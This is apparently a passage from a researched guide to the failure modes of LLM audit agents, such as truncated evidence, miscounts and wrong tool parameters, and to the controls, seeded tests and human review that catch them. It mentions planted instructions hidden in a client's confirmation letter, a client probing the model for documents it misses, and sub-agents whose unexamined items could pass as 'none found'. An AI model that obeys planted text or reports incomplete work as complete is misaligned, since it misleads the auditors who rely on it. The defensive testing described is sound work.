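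Questions that draw on several documents are harder than single look-ups. *Scalable and Reliable Evaluation of AI Knowledge Retrieval Systems* (2026) found that the open model Qwen3-235B, given 128,000 tokens of input, scored 92.3% on facts from one document but 75.5% on counts, comparisons and totals across several. A smaller model, Qwen3-Next-80B, fell from 92.6% to 59.6% on the cross-document questions as the input grew from 32,000 to 200,000 tokens. The paper suggests splitting such questions into single-document look-ups.

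A language model can miscount even a short list. In *OpenQlaw* (2026), which describes an agent for analysing materials, a model counted the records in its input correctly in 40% of trials with plain text and 42% with a structured list. Its accuracy fell sharply beyond about 15 records, and it increasingly gave estimates. Ordinary code counted correctly in all 684 trials.

In the test reported in *When Agent Memory Needs to Compute* (2026), 70% of the allowed text came from the start of a record and 30% from the end, so long records lost their middle. Most of the model's errors on long software records arose because the relevant steps had been cut. The model also miscounted when it had every step, mostly by counting too many.

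An agent may also fail to open the right file. In *Same Simulation, Different Evidence*, Zhang, Chundur and colleagues (2026) saved a chemistry simulator's long report to a file and gave the agents a table of contents. GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4 didn't open the report in 42% to 60% of runs, compared with about 10% for Claude Sonnet 4.6. The GPT models usually answered from a file they had created, which gave the same result to more digits, and they often cut off the extra digits instead of rounding.

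With the simulation held fixed, delivering the report this way lowered GPT-5.2's accuracy by 9.4 percentage points but caused no net loss for GPT-5.4. Telling the agents to round correctly didn't help, but telling them which file to trust almost completely ended the skipping. They then answered correctly about 99% of the time when they had seen the right value. An audit agent could likewise rely on its own notes about the ledger, so its instructions should name the ledger extract as the source for every figure.

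### Counting what reached the model

When the harness has to shorten a result, the wording of the notice seems to matter. *TurnCost* (Kumar and Pandey, 2026) analysed 600 published runs by coding agents. Only 518 of 56,164 tool results (0.92%) carried a notice that the software had cut them, but 367 of the 600 runs contained at least one. When the notice included advice on what to do, such as how to narrow the search (468 cases), the agent's next action was a narrower query 76.9% of the time, compared with 44.0% after the 50 notices without advice.

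Kumar and Pandey only observed these runs, so differences between the tasks or the software could explain part of the gap. The data also don't show whether the agents recovered the missing text. Narrowing the query would also be wrong when a manager has asked for all 1,240 invoices. For an audit, the notice should say how much is missing and how to get it: "Invoices 1 to 166 of 1,240, worth £2.5m of £18.6m. The next page starts at invoice 167."

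The harness should cut only between records, which would divide Wexcombe's list into eight pages. It should send all eight without waiting for the agent to request them, because Sehgal and colleagues cite research in which agents rarely used tools for recalling missing text. The pages should come from a saved copy of the list. Otherwise, if someone at Wexcombe posts or deletes an invoice after one page is sent and before the next, later rows may move by one place and the agent could miss an invoice or read one twice.

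The next step is a control total, a long-established audit check that compares a count or sum taken independently from the source with what the agent processed. Code runs a separate query for the number and value of open invoices, then compares the result with the rows the harness passed to the model. With the 20,000-character cap, the check would fail because the harness passed only 166 of the 1,240 invoices. The model shouldn't do the counting itself, given how badly the one in *OpenQlaw* counted.

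The harness should also keep a list of all the invoice numbers in a file outside the context window, where no summary can shorten it. Each invoice starts as "not examined", and the agent changes this to "agreed", "exception" or "evidence missing". At the end, code adds up the entries. The result might look like this (the last four rows are invented for illustration):

| Wexcombe's open invoices | Number | Value |
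|---|---|---|
| In the ledger | 1,240 | £18.6m |
| Passed to the model | 1,240 | £18.6m |
| Agreed | 1,089 | £16.6m |
| Exception | 4 | £0.2m |
| Evidence missing | 9 | £0.1m |
| Not examined | 138 | £1.7m |

The control totals match here, but 138 invoices, worth almost three times materiality in total, have no result. Code should block any conclusion about the whole population until the last row is zero or an auditor has accepted the gap. Each sub-agent should also return the number of invoices it received, the number it examined and any exceptions. The sub-agent that stopped after 90 of its 155 invoices would then have to report 65 as not examined, and the main agent couldn't treat the missing results as "none found".

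For contracts and other documents, the harness can compare the number of pages in the PDF with the number that produced text, and check for gaps in the clause numbers. These checks require few resources and would catch a contract that arrived without its last ten pages.

### What the totals miss

A matching total shows that the rows arrived, and the list of invoices shows that the agent recorded a result for each, but the model may still not have compared anything. It could, for example, mark the last 200 invoices on a long list "agreed" in a single step. The harness can make this harder by requiring the delivery note number with each result and checking in its log that the model received that note. To find out whether the model would detect a mismatch between an invoice and its note, a firm has to plant known errors.

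Totals can also agree by accident. If a listing contains one £15,000 invoice twice and leaves out another £15,000 invoice, the count and the sum are both right. Comparing the invoice numbers catches this and takes almost no extra work.

Missing words don't affect a total. Suppose clause 9 of Wexcombe's contract with a distributor sets the delivery terms, then lets the distributor return unsold valves within 180 days. If the harness splits the contract into fixed-length passages, the one the agent retrieves could end just before the right of return. Every amount would still match, and the agent would probably treat the sale as final. Under IFRS 15, Wexcombe shouldn't recognise revenue for valves it expects the distributor to return.

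Checking the clause numbers wouldn't reveal the missing words, because they are inside a clause. The harness can retrieve whole clauses and flag any passage that stops mid-sentence. But if a converter drops a complete sentence, the remaining text may show no sign of it, so an auditor should read the original documents for the largest contracts.

A control total can also be incomplete. If code calculates it using the same wrong date as the agent's query, the two figures will match despite the error. A sale never entered in the ledger will be missing from both figures, so the auditor still needs the completeness test that starts from the delivery notes, and should check that the notes' serial numbers have no gaps.

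## Wrong parameters in tool calls

When an agent queries the ledger with a wrong date, the model receives complete and accurate results for that date instead of the one it should have used.

### From a request to a call

The harness gives the model each tool's name, purpose and schema, which lists the parameters, their types and which are required. The model writes the tool's name first, then a value for each parameter. A value can come from the request or from an earlier tool result. If neither supplies one, the model may guess a usual value. The harness checks the call against the schema and turns it into a ledger query.

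Suppose the manager asks for Wexcombe's open invoices above £100,000, and the model writes `list_open_invoices(as_at="2026-03-31", amount_above=100000)`. The tool exists and both parameters have the right type. But the ledger's amount column is in thousands, so the query looks for invoices above £100m. It runs without error and returns nothing. The agent then writes in the workpaper that Wexcombe had no open invoices above £100,000, so nobody tests the 22 it did have, worth £4.1m in total, or nearly seven times materiality.

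A reviewer reading the log might miss the error, because the manager asked for £100,000 and the call contains 100000. The correct value, 100 (in thousands of pounds), would look like a mistake.

A wrong date can be harder to notice because the query still returns results. Wexcombe's cut-off test checks that sales near the year end are recorded in the right year. Its financial year ends on 31 March 2026, but an agent might use 31 December because many companies' years end then. The agent would get a list of real invoices from late December and early January, most of which would probably agree with their delivery notes. Even a mismatch wouldn't matter much, since both months fall in the same financial year. The list would leave out the £180,000 invoice of 30 March, so £150,000 of revenue would stay in the wrong year.

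### Eight ways to ask the wrong question

The calls in this table are invented, and every one of them could pass a schema check.

| Error | What the agent does at Wexcombe | What comes back |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong entity or account | Asks for Aldersea Marine instead of Aldersea Pumps | Another customer's invoices |
| Wrong period | Runs the cut-off test to 31 December | Sales from the middle of the financial year |
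| Wrong unit or currency | Sends 100000 to a column in thousands | Nothing |
| Reversed sign | Looks for credit notes above zero, though the ledger records them as negative amounts | Nothing |
| Wrong threshold | Uses materiality, £600,000, instead of £100,000 | At most three of the 22 large invoices |
| Invented identifier | Guesses that Aldersea's customer code is ALD-001 | Nothing, or a stranger's invoices |
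| Omitted filter | Leaves out the date, so the tool uses today's | A list without the invoices that customers have paid since March |
| Wrong tool | Searches the uploaded PDFs instead of the ledger | Only the invoices that the client uploaded |

Researchers classify these errors in several ways, not all of which suit an audit. *Diagnosing with Insights* (2026) counts a tool call as faulty if it breaks the tool's specification, for example by leaving out a required parameter or naming a tool that doesn't exist. The £100,000 query is not faulty by that definition. *CRITICTOOL* (2025) suits an audit better because it separates errors in parameter names from errors in parameter values.

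*ToolCritic* (2025) separates required parameters from optional ones and associates the latter with "non-critical parameters". That may be fair for a chatbot that books restaurants, but in the omitted-filter example the optional date determines which invoices the agent sees, and the invoices it misses are the ones with the best evidence of payment.

### How often models fill in the wrong value

*Getting the Parameters Right* (Yu, Sun et al., 2026) reports a preliminary audit of failed tool calls by seven leading models. Only 2.1% of the failed calls broke the schema. The rest were well formed but had a wrong value. The paper doesn't describe the audit further, so the exact figure deserves some caution.

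Their main experiment is better documented. They adapted several benchmarks so that the model received the right tool and the results of earlier calls, and had to fill in only the parameters. A call counted as correct only if every parameter was right.

| Share of calls with every parameter right | Claude Opus 4.7, no examples | Claude Opus 4.7, three examples | GPT-5.4, no examples | GPT-5.4, three examples |
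|---|---|---|---|---|
| ParamBench (cloud networking) | 29.4% | 34.5% | 32.4% | 41.3% |
| NESTFUL (chains of calls) | 33.4% | 42.0% | 28.2% | 32.0% |
| BFCL (general function calls) | 53.5% | 63.8% | 5.7% | 61.6% |
| API-Bank (general function calls) | 69.0% | 71.2% | 67.3% | 71.2% |
| xLAM (general function calls) | 81.6% | 83.6% | 78.2% | 83.6% |

The 5.7% came from a format problem. Without examples, GPT-5.4 failed to write calls that the software could read, and three examples mostly fixed this. The same examples helped much less on ParamBench, where the models had to work out values. One request gave a time window in Beijing time, but the tool expected Coordinated Universal Time. This conversion resembles the one from pounds to thousands of pounds. The model also had to copy a database's identifier from an earlier result and choose three metric names that fitted the reported symptoms.

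A model can get most values right and still score low here. With three examples, Claude Opus 4.7 scored 78.5% on ParamBench when each correct field earned credit, but only 34.5% when the whole call had to be correct. The tests outside ParamBench may also be too harsh, because Yu and colleagues cut each earlier result to 280 characters, which may have removed values that the model needed. Both models now have successors, and none of these benchmarks covers ledgers.

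Some models still make format errors. *The Calls are Coming from Inside the Model* (2026) found that most models it tested made type errors as well as value errors. watt-tool-70B, a specialised tool-calling model, got 97.5% of calls to single Python tools right, but only 65% of calls to Java tools. A firm's format error rate will therefore depend on how it builds its tools, but at least the harness can detect those errors.

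Even a low error rate matters over a whole test. The check on Wexcombe's 22 large invoices needs one call for the list and, if each document takes a separate call, 66 more. If 1% of calls had a wrong value and the errors were independent, the chance of at least one error would be 49%. Fetching the wrong delivery note would usually cause a false exception, which an auditor can clear up. An error in the call for the list does more harm, because that call determines which invoices the agent tests.

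### Agents rarely notice

An agent could in principle notice from an odd result that its call was wrong, and try again. *Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) tested this by changing one value in an agent's first call after the model had written it but before it ran. The new value was wrong but valid, such as Manchester instead of London or a date shifted by 180 days. The agent then received the result of the altered call and carried on.

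In 1,085 pairs of runs with and without the change, the share of wrong answers rose from 52.4% to 74.5%. In the 376 pairs where the altered run had no rejected calls, the share rose from 26.3% to 71.0%. Of the 286 answers that went from right to wrong, 157 came from runs in which the agent never repeated the call with the correct value.

The tools simulated calendars, weather services, shops and medical records, and the seven models were old ones such as GPT-4.1-mini and DeepSeek-V3. A current model might recover more often. But it may still miss the error when a wrong parameter returns a plausible result, such as the weather in Manchester instead of London, or a list of December invoices instead of March ones.

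The damage was also easy to miss. When three language models judged the same answers, they put the increase in errors at 2.5 percentage points instead of 22. The judges compared each answer with a short task description that didn't contain the correct result. An audit reviewer who reads the agent's conclusion without the query behind it has a similar problem.

Gurram also found that in 360 of the 945 tasks he could check, the benchmark's stored "correct" calls contradicted the user's request. If he had scored the agents against those calls, their accuracy without any altered values would have been 27.5% instead of 46.8%. Some of the apparent errors would have come from the test itself, as with the scoring software for *NumTrace*.

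### What the finance benchmarks leave out

*Benchmarks Are Not Validation* (2026) argues that in finance, errors in choosing tools and passing parameters can matter more than how fluent the answer is. However, the main tests of financial tool use focus on the choice of tool.

Cao, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models in *FinTrace* on 800 financial questions, with access to 247 tools. Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest for choosing tools, at 0.896 out of 1, but its final answers averaged only 3.34 out of 5 for quality. Cao and colleagues conclude that models struggle to reason over the data they retrieve. That is probably part of the explanation, but wrong parameters could also contribute, and none of the benchmark's nine measures scores parameter values separately. *FinMCP-Bench* (2026) compares the tools an agent used with a reference list, so the £100,000 query would get full marks.

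*Standard Benchmarks Fail* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) proposed ten measures for the Safety-Aware Evaluation Agent, which uses a language model to look for risks in the record of another agent's work. The measures include hallucination, out-of-date information and the spread of early mistakes to later steps. A wrong parameter could count as an early mistake, but none of the ten measures is specifically for wrong parameters.

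The measure for spreading mistakes was also unreliable. It runs from 0 to 100, with higher scores meaning more risk. On finance-management tasks, GPT-4o as the evaluator gave unsafe runs a higher average score than safe runs, as it should (38.6 versus 0.8). On bank and PayPal tasks, however, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored safe runs as riskier than unsafe ones (37.5 versus 23.3). *From Tasks to Teams* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up for teams of agents, adds a layer of checks on how the agents interact.

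There seems to be no published rate of wrong parameter values in financial tool calls, let alone in audit, so a firm would have to measure its own.

### What descriptions and error messages change

Naming the parameter in Wexcombe's tool `amount_above_gbp_thousands` instead of `amount_above` would show the model the unit just before it writes the value. In Gurram's experiment, the harness listed the tools but not their parameter names, and some models wrote `duration` where the tool expected `duration_minutes`. A harness that omits parameter names also omits any units in them.

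*Towards a Standard, Enterprise-Relevant Agentic AI Benchmark* (Roig, 2025) includes an easier version of some database tasks, with more obvious column names and hints about the procedure. An audit firm can add a plain label to each of a client's columns, even though it can't rename them. *Verification-Guided Context Optimization for Tool Calling via Hierarchical LLMs-as-Editors* (2025) has a model compare wrong calls with the correct ones and rewrite the tool descriptions to prevent the same errors. The causes it looks for include misunderstood parameters and confusion between similar ones, such as an invoice date and a posting date.

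Good descriptions make errors less likely, but they don't stop a model from copying the manager's 100000 straight into the call.

Error messages help only when a call fails, and they should include the agent's next step. *Finance Agent Benchmark* (2025) reports that GPT-4o Mini often repeated the same search of company filings despite persistent errors. A message such as "unknown customer code" can also do harm if the agent guesses again, because its next guess may be a real code for the wrong customer. A better message would direct the agent to a customer search.

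The harness can also return a message when a call succeeds but the result looks suspicious. Instead of an empty list, the agent would read: "No open invoices above £100,000,000. The ledger has 1,240 open invoices, worth £18.6m in total." A capable model would probably notice that the threshold was wrong.

Some published advice on error messages would be wrong for an audit. *Enhancing Tool Learning in Large Language Models with Hierarchical Error Checklists* (2025) treats an optional parameter as redundant if the user's request doesn't call for it. An audit manager may well ask for "the large open invoices" without repeating the year-end date, and the agent should still send it.

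Counting tool errors is a poor way to find wrong answers. Gurram tried a monitor that stopped an agent after its second tool error, or when its answer contained a number that appeared in no tool result. The monitor stopped 186 tasks. In a run without the monitor, GPT-4o-mini had answered 100 of those tasks wrongly. Stopping 186 tasks at random would have caught about 130 wrong answers.

### Checks before the call runs

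A schema can set limits as well as types, but when a tool serves many clients, no single limit suits them all. An amount of 100000 is sensible for a ledger in pounds but absurd for Wexcombe's. The harness therefore needs information about the client.

The simplest way to prevent unit errors is for the tool to require an amount, a currency and a scale instead of a bare number. The model then writes 100,000, GBP and "pounds", and code converts this to 100 thousand pounds, entered as 100. For credit notes, the model can choose the document type from a list, and code can add the minus sign.

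For customers and accounts, the harness can reject any code that doesn't exist in the ledger. If there are too many codes to list in the tool's description, it can reject any code that an earlier search in the same session didn't return. This blocks an invented code such as ALD-001, but not the real code for Aldersea Marine.

The model shouldn't choose the year end, the company, the reporting currency or the threshold for large invoices. These values stay the same throughout the test, and the audit team has already recorded them in the engagement file, so the harness can insert them. It can also calculate related dates, such as the two weeks around the year end for the cut-off test. This prevents the December error, provided that the file is right. If someone typed 31 December into the file, every test would use that wrong date.

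Range checks compare a value with the client's data. A query with a threshold above the largest open invoice will return nothing, so the harness should hold it and require an explanation. A date check can miss a wrong date such as 31 December 2025, which would pass because it falls within Wexcombe's financial year.

*Explanation-Bound Tool Execution for AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) describes a more general check. The agent has to state what it expects a call to do, and code compares that statement and the call with facts the model can't alter, such as the purpose of the request and the limits on amounts and records. The code then allows the call, blocks it or sends it to a person.

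In 136 scenarios that Zhu and Wang wrote themselves, the code always gave the specified result, which mainly shows that it follows its own rules. Agreement was lower when commercial models generated the statements, at 156 of 224 attempts. The numerical rules are designed for security and set upper limits on what an agent can do, so a query that returns no records satisfies any limit on records. An audit firm would have to add lower limits, such as the smallest number of invoices that a test should cover.

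A firm that runs an open model could also use the model's internal state to detect wrong values. Yu and colleagues trained a simple classifier on a model's internal state just before it wrote each value, to predict whether the value would be right. Given one right and one wrong value, the classifier rated the right one more likely to be correct about 99% of the time on the task it was trained for, but only 77% of the time on a different benchmark. It would need retraining for a firm's own tools, and firms that rent a commercial model usually can't see its internal state.

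### Checks after the call runs

The harness should put a plain restatement of the query beside its result, both in the model's input and in the workpaper. For the bad query, the restatement would read: "Wexcombe Valves Ltd, trade receivables open at 31 March 2026, above £100,000,000: 0 of 1,240 invoices." A manager who asked for £100,000 could see the mistake in seconds.

Code has to write this restatement from the query that ran. If the model wrote it, it would probably give the intended threshold, "above £100,000", instead of the one in the query. The restatement should also include values the tool filled in by default, so that a missing date is visible. Its accuracy depends on the harness having the right units for the ledger. If a ledger in thousands is recorded as being in pounds, the harness will convert nothing and describe the query as "above £100,000". The team can test this setting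 once, at the start of the audit, by comparing the ledger's total of 18,600 with the £18.6m in the draft accounts.

A second query helps if it reaches the answer in a different way. Asking for the ten largest open invoices, with no threshold, would expose the error, because the first invoice listed must be at least 186 in the ledger's units, the average of the 22 large invoices. Adding up the invoices above and below the threshold isn't enough, because with a threshold of 100000 the two parts are 0 and 18,600, which still give the right total. For the cut-off test, the second query could ask for sales in the last accounting period of the year, without giving a date.

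| Control | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Schema validation | Missing parameters, unknown tools, text in place of a number | Every call in the table of eight errors |
| Amounts with a currency and scale | Pounds sent to a column in thousands | The wrong threshold in the right unit |
| Lists of permitted values | Invented codes; reversed signs, if the model chooses a document type | A real code for the wrong customer |
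| Values from the engagement file | Wrong year end, company or threshold; omitted date | A mistake in the file |
| Range checks | A threshold above the largest invoice | 31 December, and other plausible values |
| Restatement beside the result | Any of the eight, if a reader compares it with the request | A wrong unit setting, or a reader who skims |
| Second query by another route | Results that are empty or too short | An error that both queries share |
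| Approval before a write | A wrong recipient or amount, before it does harm | Every query that only reads |

A person asked to approve all 67 calls in the Wexcombe test would soon be clicking without reading. Approval is more practical for writes (calls that send or change something), which are less frequent and can be hard to undo. If the agent prepares a letter asking Aldersea Pumps to confirm its balance and copies 410 from the ledger, the letter will ask about a debt of £410 instead of £410,000. An auditor should see the finished letter and the recipient before it goes out, and the harness should send exactly what the auditor approved. Zhu and Wang also recommend, but didn't test, having the software check the facts again after approval in case they have changed. If Wexcombe posts a late credit note to Aldersea's account while the letter is waiting, the harness should return the letter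 to the auditor with the new balance.

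## Testing the agent and reviewing its work

An auditor who approves a confirmation letter can see the recipient and the balance, but can't tell how often the agent gets either of them wrong. An audit firm can measure this with a method software testers call seeding. The firm plants errors in a set of client files, runs the agent over them and counts how many the agent reports.

### Planting known errors

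The firm can copy the files of a finished audit, with the client's permission and with names changed. It should put the errors into the PDFs and a test version of the ledger. Errors pasted straight into the model's input would test only the model, and evidence is often corrupted before the model reads it.

| Failure | What the firm plants | What should happen |
|---|---|---|
| Missed exception | A delivery note dated 2 April for an invoice of 30 March | The agent reports the exception with the right amount |
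| False citation | A client memo that relies on the nonexistent IFRIC 31, and a question that nothing in the library answers | The agent rejects the memo's authority and leaves the other one blank |
| Truncated file | A contract without its last ten pages, and a long ledger listing with a false invoice in the final rows | The harness reports the missing pages, and the agent examines the final rows |
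| Planted instruction | A confirmation letter with a request to record the ledger balance, in visible, white and split-view versions | The agent records the difference and flags the text |
| Wrong parameter | A ledger in thousands, a 30 June year end and two customers with similar names | The agent sends the right query |

Someone has to read the log to score the last row, because an agent can send a wrong query and still reach the right conclusion by luck.

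Each letter with a planted instruction needs a matching copy without it. If the agent misses the discrepancy in both versions, the instruction probably didn't cause the miss. The test also needs plenty of correct files, because an agent that flagged everything would catch every planted error. Even a 2% false-alarm rate on Wexcombe's 1,240 invoices would give the audit team about 25 items to clear.

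People who didn't build the agent should write the errors planted to test it. The builders would mostly plant the kinds they had already thought of, which the agent is most likely to catch.

### What 300 clean results establish

Suppose the firm plants 300 exceptions and the agent reports all of them. Its true miss rate may still be above zero. If the agent misses a proportion *p* of such cases, and the misses are independent, the chance of 300 results without a miss is (1 − *p*)^300. The rate at which that chance falls to 5% is:

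(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

An agent with a miss rate of 1% or more would complete 300 test cases without a miss less than 5% of the time. A clean run of 300 therefore gives a 95% upper bound of about 1% on the miss rate. For any clean run, the bound is roughly three divided by the number of cases, so a bound of 0.1% requires about 3,000 cases, while 59 are enough for 5%. One miss among the 300 raises the bound to about 1.6%.

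A bound of 1% would be good enough for many audit tests. In the earlier example, it would put detection risk at 10.9%, compared with 14.5% from missing 5%.

But the bound applies to the average failure rate across all the test cases. If the 300 cases consist of 75 for each of the four failures, the bound for any one failure is 3.9%. A lack of independence between cases can weaken the bound even more. If a tester writes ten exceptions and makes 30 copies of each with different names and amounts, an agent that recognises one copy will probably recognise the other 29. The test may then contain only ten independent cases, and ten clean results give a bound of 26%.

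The test cases also have to resemble the ones the agent will handle in practice. Accurate results on typed English invoices are only weak evidence that the agent will read handwritten Polish delivery notes correctly.

### Why the bound excludes attackers and updates

The calculation assumes that the next case is a random draw from the same pool, but a dishonest client can choose what to submit. Suppose the agent misses 1% of similar cases, roughly the highest rate consistent with 300 clean results. A finance director with a copy of the same commercial model could try 300 different layouts and wordings, and would have about a 95% chance of finding at least one that the model misses. The director would then submit that version. If the model behaves the same way each time, the miss rate on that document is close to 100%, even though the average across similar cases is still 1%.

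An attacker who had to guess the firm's instructions would find the real attack harder, but adding more fixed test cases won't solve the problem. The firm needs testers who see each result and try again, and it should report how many attempts they made, because the agent's resistance falls as attempts increase.

The bound also no longer applies after an update, because the 300 results came from a different system. A new model, converter or prompt may do better or worse, and the old results can't show which. The FRC lists material changes to components among the reasons to certify a tool again, along with a new use, observed problems, revised standards and the passage of time.

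A firm can ask its supplier to keep the model version fixed, and it can rerun part of the test whenever something changes. If an update raised the miss rate to 5%, a run of 59 cases would have a 95% chance of showing at least one miss. But an agent whose rate was still 1% would also miss at least one case about 45% of the time, so a single miss should lead to a larger test rather than immediate withdrawal.

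The firm should also hold some cases back from the developers. Correcting the prompt after every failure is a sensible way to build the agent, but it will eventually produce a clean run on the cases the developers have been looking at, so the bound has to come from cases they have not seen.

### The FRC's four groups of mitigation

Testing is one of four ways the FRC suggests a firm can reduce the risk of faulty output. Under system design and development, the firm breaks work into smaller steps, adds fixed rules and controls updates. Certification means examining and testing a tool for a particular use. Staff education and governance covers training and rules on when and how people may use the tool. The fourth is review and oversight by a person, who may check the final output or approve steps along the way.

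The FRC lets firms trade off testing and review. If a tool does consistently well in tests and staff know how to use it, firms may review its work less. If auditors write their own prompts, the central tests are a weaker guide to how the tool will perform, and more review may be appropriate. The guidance includes two hypothetical examples that show how much the balance between testing and review can vary.

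In the first example, a tool summarises a company's board minutes so that the auditor can focus on the parts that matter. It splits the minutes into passages with fixed identifiers, summarises each meeting, looks for themes across all the meetings and merges the results. The auditor must still read the minutes. The imaginary firm considered a more elaborate system that might have needed less review, but it wasn't confident that current models would be consistent enough.

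The FRC says a model is less likely to make things up if it has to cite a source for each statement. That seems to conflict with Naser's finding that requests for citations produce invented ones. The difference is probably that the minutes are in the model's input and code can reject an identifier that doesn't exist, while a model that cites from memory has neither advantage.

In the second example, a tool helps the auditor choose which sales contracts to test. A model extracts terms such as refunds and contingent payments and evaluates the less obvious ones, then code calculates a risk score. The auditor tests the contracts that score above a threshold. By default, nobody reviews the classification of each contract. The auditor checks that the overall result fits what the team knows about the company, answers questions that the tool refers to a person, and watches for signs of a wider problem.

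The FRC reasons that without contract-by-contract review, the tool's performance in testing is "a good proxy" for its performance in use. This is true if the client's contracts resemble the test contracts and the model receives them in full. If the tool misses a clause that lets a customer return its purchases, and the contract's score falls below the threshold, the auditor never opens that contract. Careful work on the selected contracts is unlikely to reveal the problem, because those are the ones the tool got right.

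A firm could cover this gap with little work by having a person read a random sample of the rejected contracts. If a sample of 59 contained no missed risks, the firm could be 95% confident that fewer than about 5% of the tool's rejections were wrong.

### When a less reliable tool may be acceptable

The FRC argues that a higher risk of faulty output is tolerable if total audit risk falls, and this is sound up to a point. In the earlier example, an agent that examined nearly every item reduced detection risk from 10% with sampling to 6.9%. But the four failures challenge this argument in different ways.

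Silent truncation removes the benefit that justified the extra risk. If the agent reads 166 of 1,240 invoices, and the misstatement is equally likely to be anywhere in the list, detection risk is about 87%. Averaged over many audits, the agent would do worse than the sample if this happened in more than about one audit in 25. A wrong parameter that returns an empty list is slightly worse because the agent then finds nothing, so the limit falls to about one audit in 30.

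Failures caused by planted instructions occur in the accounts that are misstated. If a determined director can raise the agent's chance of missing a misstatement to 50%, as in the earlier example, the agent loses its advantage once such directors are responsible for about 7% of misstated accounts, though nobody knows the real share.

Testing more invoices doesn't help with a misapplied authority. An agent that uses the wrong rule for the date of a sale will apply it whether it tests 71 invoices or all 1,240.

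These limits are somewhat too strict for the agent, because the 10% assumes that people recognise every misstatement they examine, and they don't. A firm that wants to use the FRC's argument should plant the same errors in work that people do and compare their results with the agent's. It also needs control totals, because without them it can hardly estimate how often evidence disappears.

### How people review a machine's work

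Automation bias can weaken human review even when reviewers can see the evidence. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, had students monitor gauges in a simple flight simulator. Some had an automated aid that announced most events. The researchers told everyone that the gauges were always right but the aid could be wrong. Students with the aid noticed 59% of the events it failed to announce, compared with 97% for students who had only the gauges. When the aid recommended an action that the gauges contradicted, students followed it about 65% of the time.

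Experience reduces automation bias but doesn't remove it. For *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
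| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Auditors have also shown the opposite bias. In *Man Versus Machine* (2022), Commerford, Dennis, Joe and Ulla gave auditors the same evidence that a client's complex estimate was wrong, but told some that it came from a human specialist and others that it came from their firm's AI system. The auditors who were told it came from the AI system proposed smaller corrections to the client's figure.

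The two biases may not cancel out, because both can favour a clean opinion. An auditor could accept an agent's "no exceptions" result because the agent is usually right, then doubt the exceptions it does report when the client has a plausible explanation. None of these experiments used a language-model agent or its workpapers, so they show that the risk is real but don't measure how large it is in an audit.

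The simulator figures show why a firm shouldn't multiply the agent's error rate by the reviewer's as if the two were independent. Suppose an agent misses 5% of exceptions, and a reviewer who would miss 3% working alone overlooks 41% of what the agent fails to report, as the students did. Together they would miss about 2% of exceptions, whereas multiplying 5% by 3% gives only 0.15%.

For a random sample of items, the reviewer could open the invoice and the delivery note and record a result before seeing the agent's. The FRC likewise says that a review may involve forming an independent view. A firm could also add a few workpapers with deliberate errors to the reviewers' queue to measure how many errors they catch, provided that it removes those workpapers before anyone relies on the file.

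### What the reviewer needs to see

The reviewer of a workpaper may have nothing like the gauges that would have shown the students the truth. In the Wexcombe test for duplicates, the workpaper can read the same whether the model received all 1,240 invoices or only 166. A reviewer who sees only the text has to reach the same verdict in both cases, however careful the review. Asking the agent whether it read everything doesn't help much either, because it has no information about rows it never received.

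The reviewer therefore needs four things besides the conclusion. The first is the original source page, not only the converted text. The second is a count of the entries the ledger held, those that reached the model and those the agent examined. The third is each query as it ran, restated by code in plain words with its units and dates. The fourth is the log, which should include the model version, the instructions, what each tool returned and what the harness passed on.

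A reviewer can't read the whole log of a long session, so they need a way to get from a conclusion to the relevant entries. *LEDGER* (Kim, Miao and Liu, 2026) describes a tool that does this for coding and data-analysis agents. The tool runs beside the agent and copies the session transcript, which ordinary code then turns into records of messages, tool calls and results. The code marks missing or unfamiliar entries instead of dropping them.

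A model then groups the records into pieces of evidence, such as a command with its output, and groups those into stages, such as inspection or validation. It adds labelled links, such as "produces" from a script to a table or "supports" from a result to a claim. In an audit version, a reviewer could start from "agreed", follow the link to the delivery note and open the tool result behind it.

Kim and colleagues tested it on two sessions with GPT-5.5. In one, the agent cleaned a set of air-quality readings and described the daily pattern. Its first script failed, and the trace connected the failure to the repair, the successful rerun and the final report. In the other, the agent added a function to a software library. After its code passed the first tests, the agent checked how the library handled missing items, added a safeguard and tested again. The final message reported one passing run,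 while the trace showed which test covered which behaviour. An audit reviewer similarly needs to know whether the agent compared an invoice with a delivery note or only with the ledger.

The links are less reliable than the records because a model infers them. Kim and colleagues warn that the links can be incomplete, unstable or wrong, so they keep the original records visible. They didn't measure whether reviewers found more errors with LEDGER, and a convincing diagram might increase automation bias. The diagram also wouldn't show an invoice that the agent never fetched, so a reviewer would still need the counts.

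### What PwC and KPMG have disclosed

According to CFO Brew's *How AI is reshaping the audit*, PwC runs many pilots and a governance process before it releases an AI tool, then calculates performance metrics every day. Staff can also look up what a tool did at any point. PwC's US firm says in *Experience beyond numbers* that professionals direct, supervise and review the work. PwC Australia has made AI training mandatory for everyone in its assurance business.

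Daily metrics could expose a harmful update within a day, but only if they included the share of seeded exceptions the agent missed. A PwC executive told CFO Brew that for many tools the bigger measure of success is whether they were helpful or made the work faster, but an agent that skipped half the evidence would also appear to work very fast.

The Irish Times reported on 18 November 2026 that KPMG had run a trial AI audit of a FTSE 250 company. Sky News Arabia's *KPMG تختبر أول عملية تدقيق شاملة بالذكاء الاصطناعي*, which drew on the Financial Times, said that KPMG spent about four months developing the system and deployed more than 100 agents. The agents collected and analysed data, documented the work and drafted conclusions at every stage of the audit. A partner reviewed and approved the trial audit, but KPMG did not use it to support its real audit opinion.

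During KPMG's trial, an agent failed to match a set of regulations to the company's documents, and auditors had to finish the task. ITPro's *KPMG says AI asks "better questions" than auditors during trial scheme* reports that staff also told the agents what to do, supplied data from earlier audits and checked the work throughout. The trial therefore tested agents with close human support, and its results may not hold if a firm later reduces the checking. The one failure KPMG described was visible, so it gives little indication of how many silent failures occurred.

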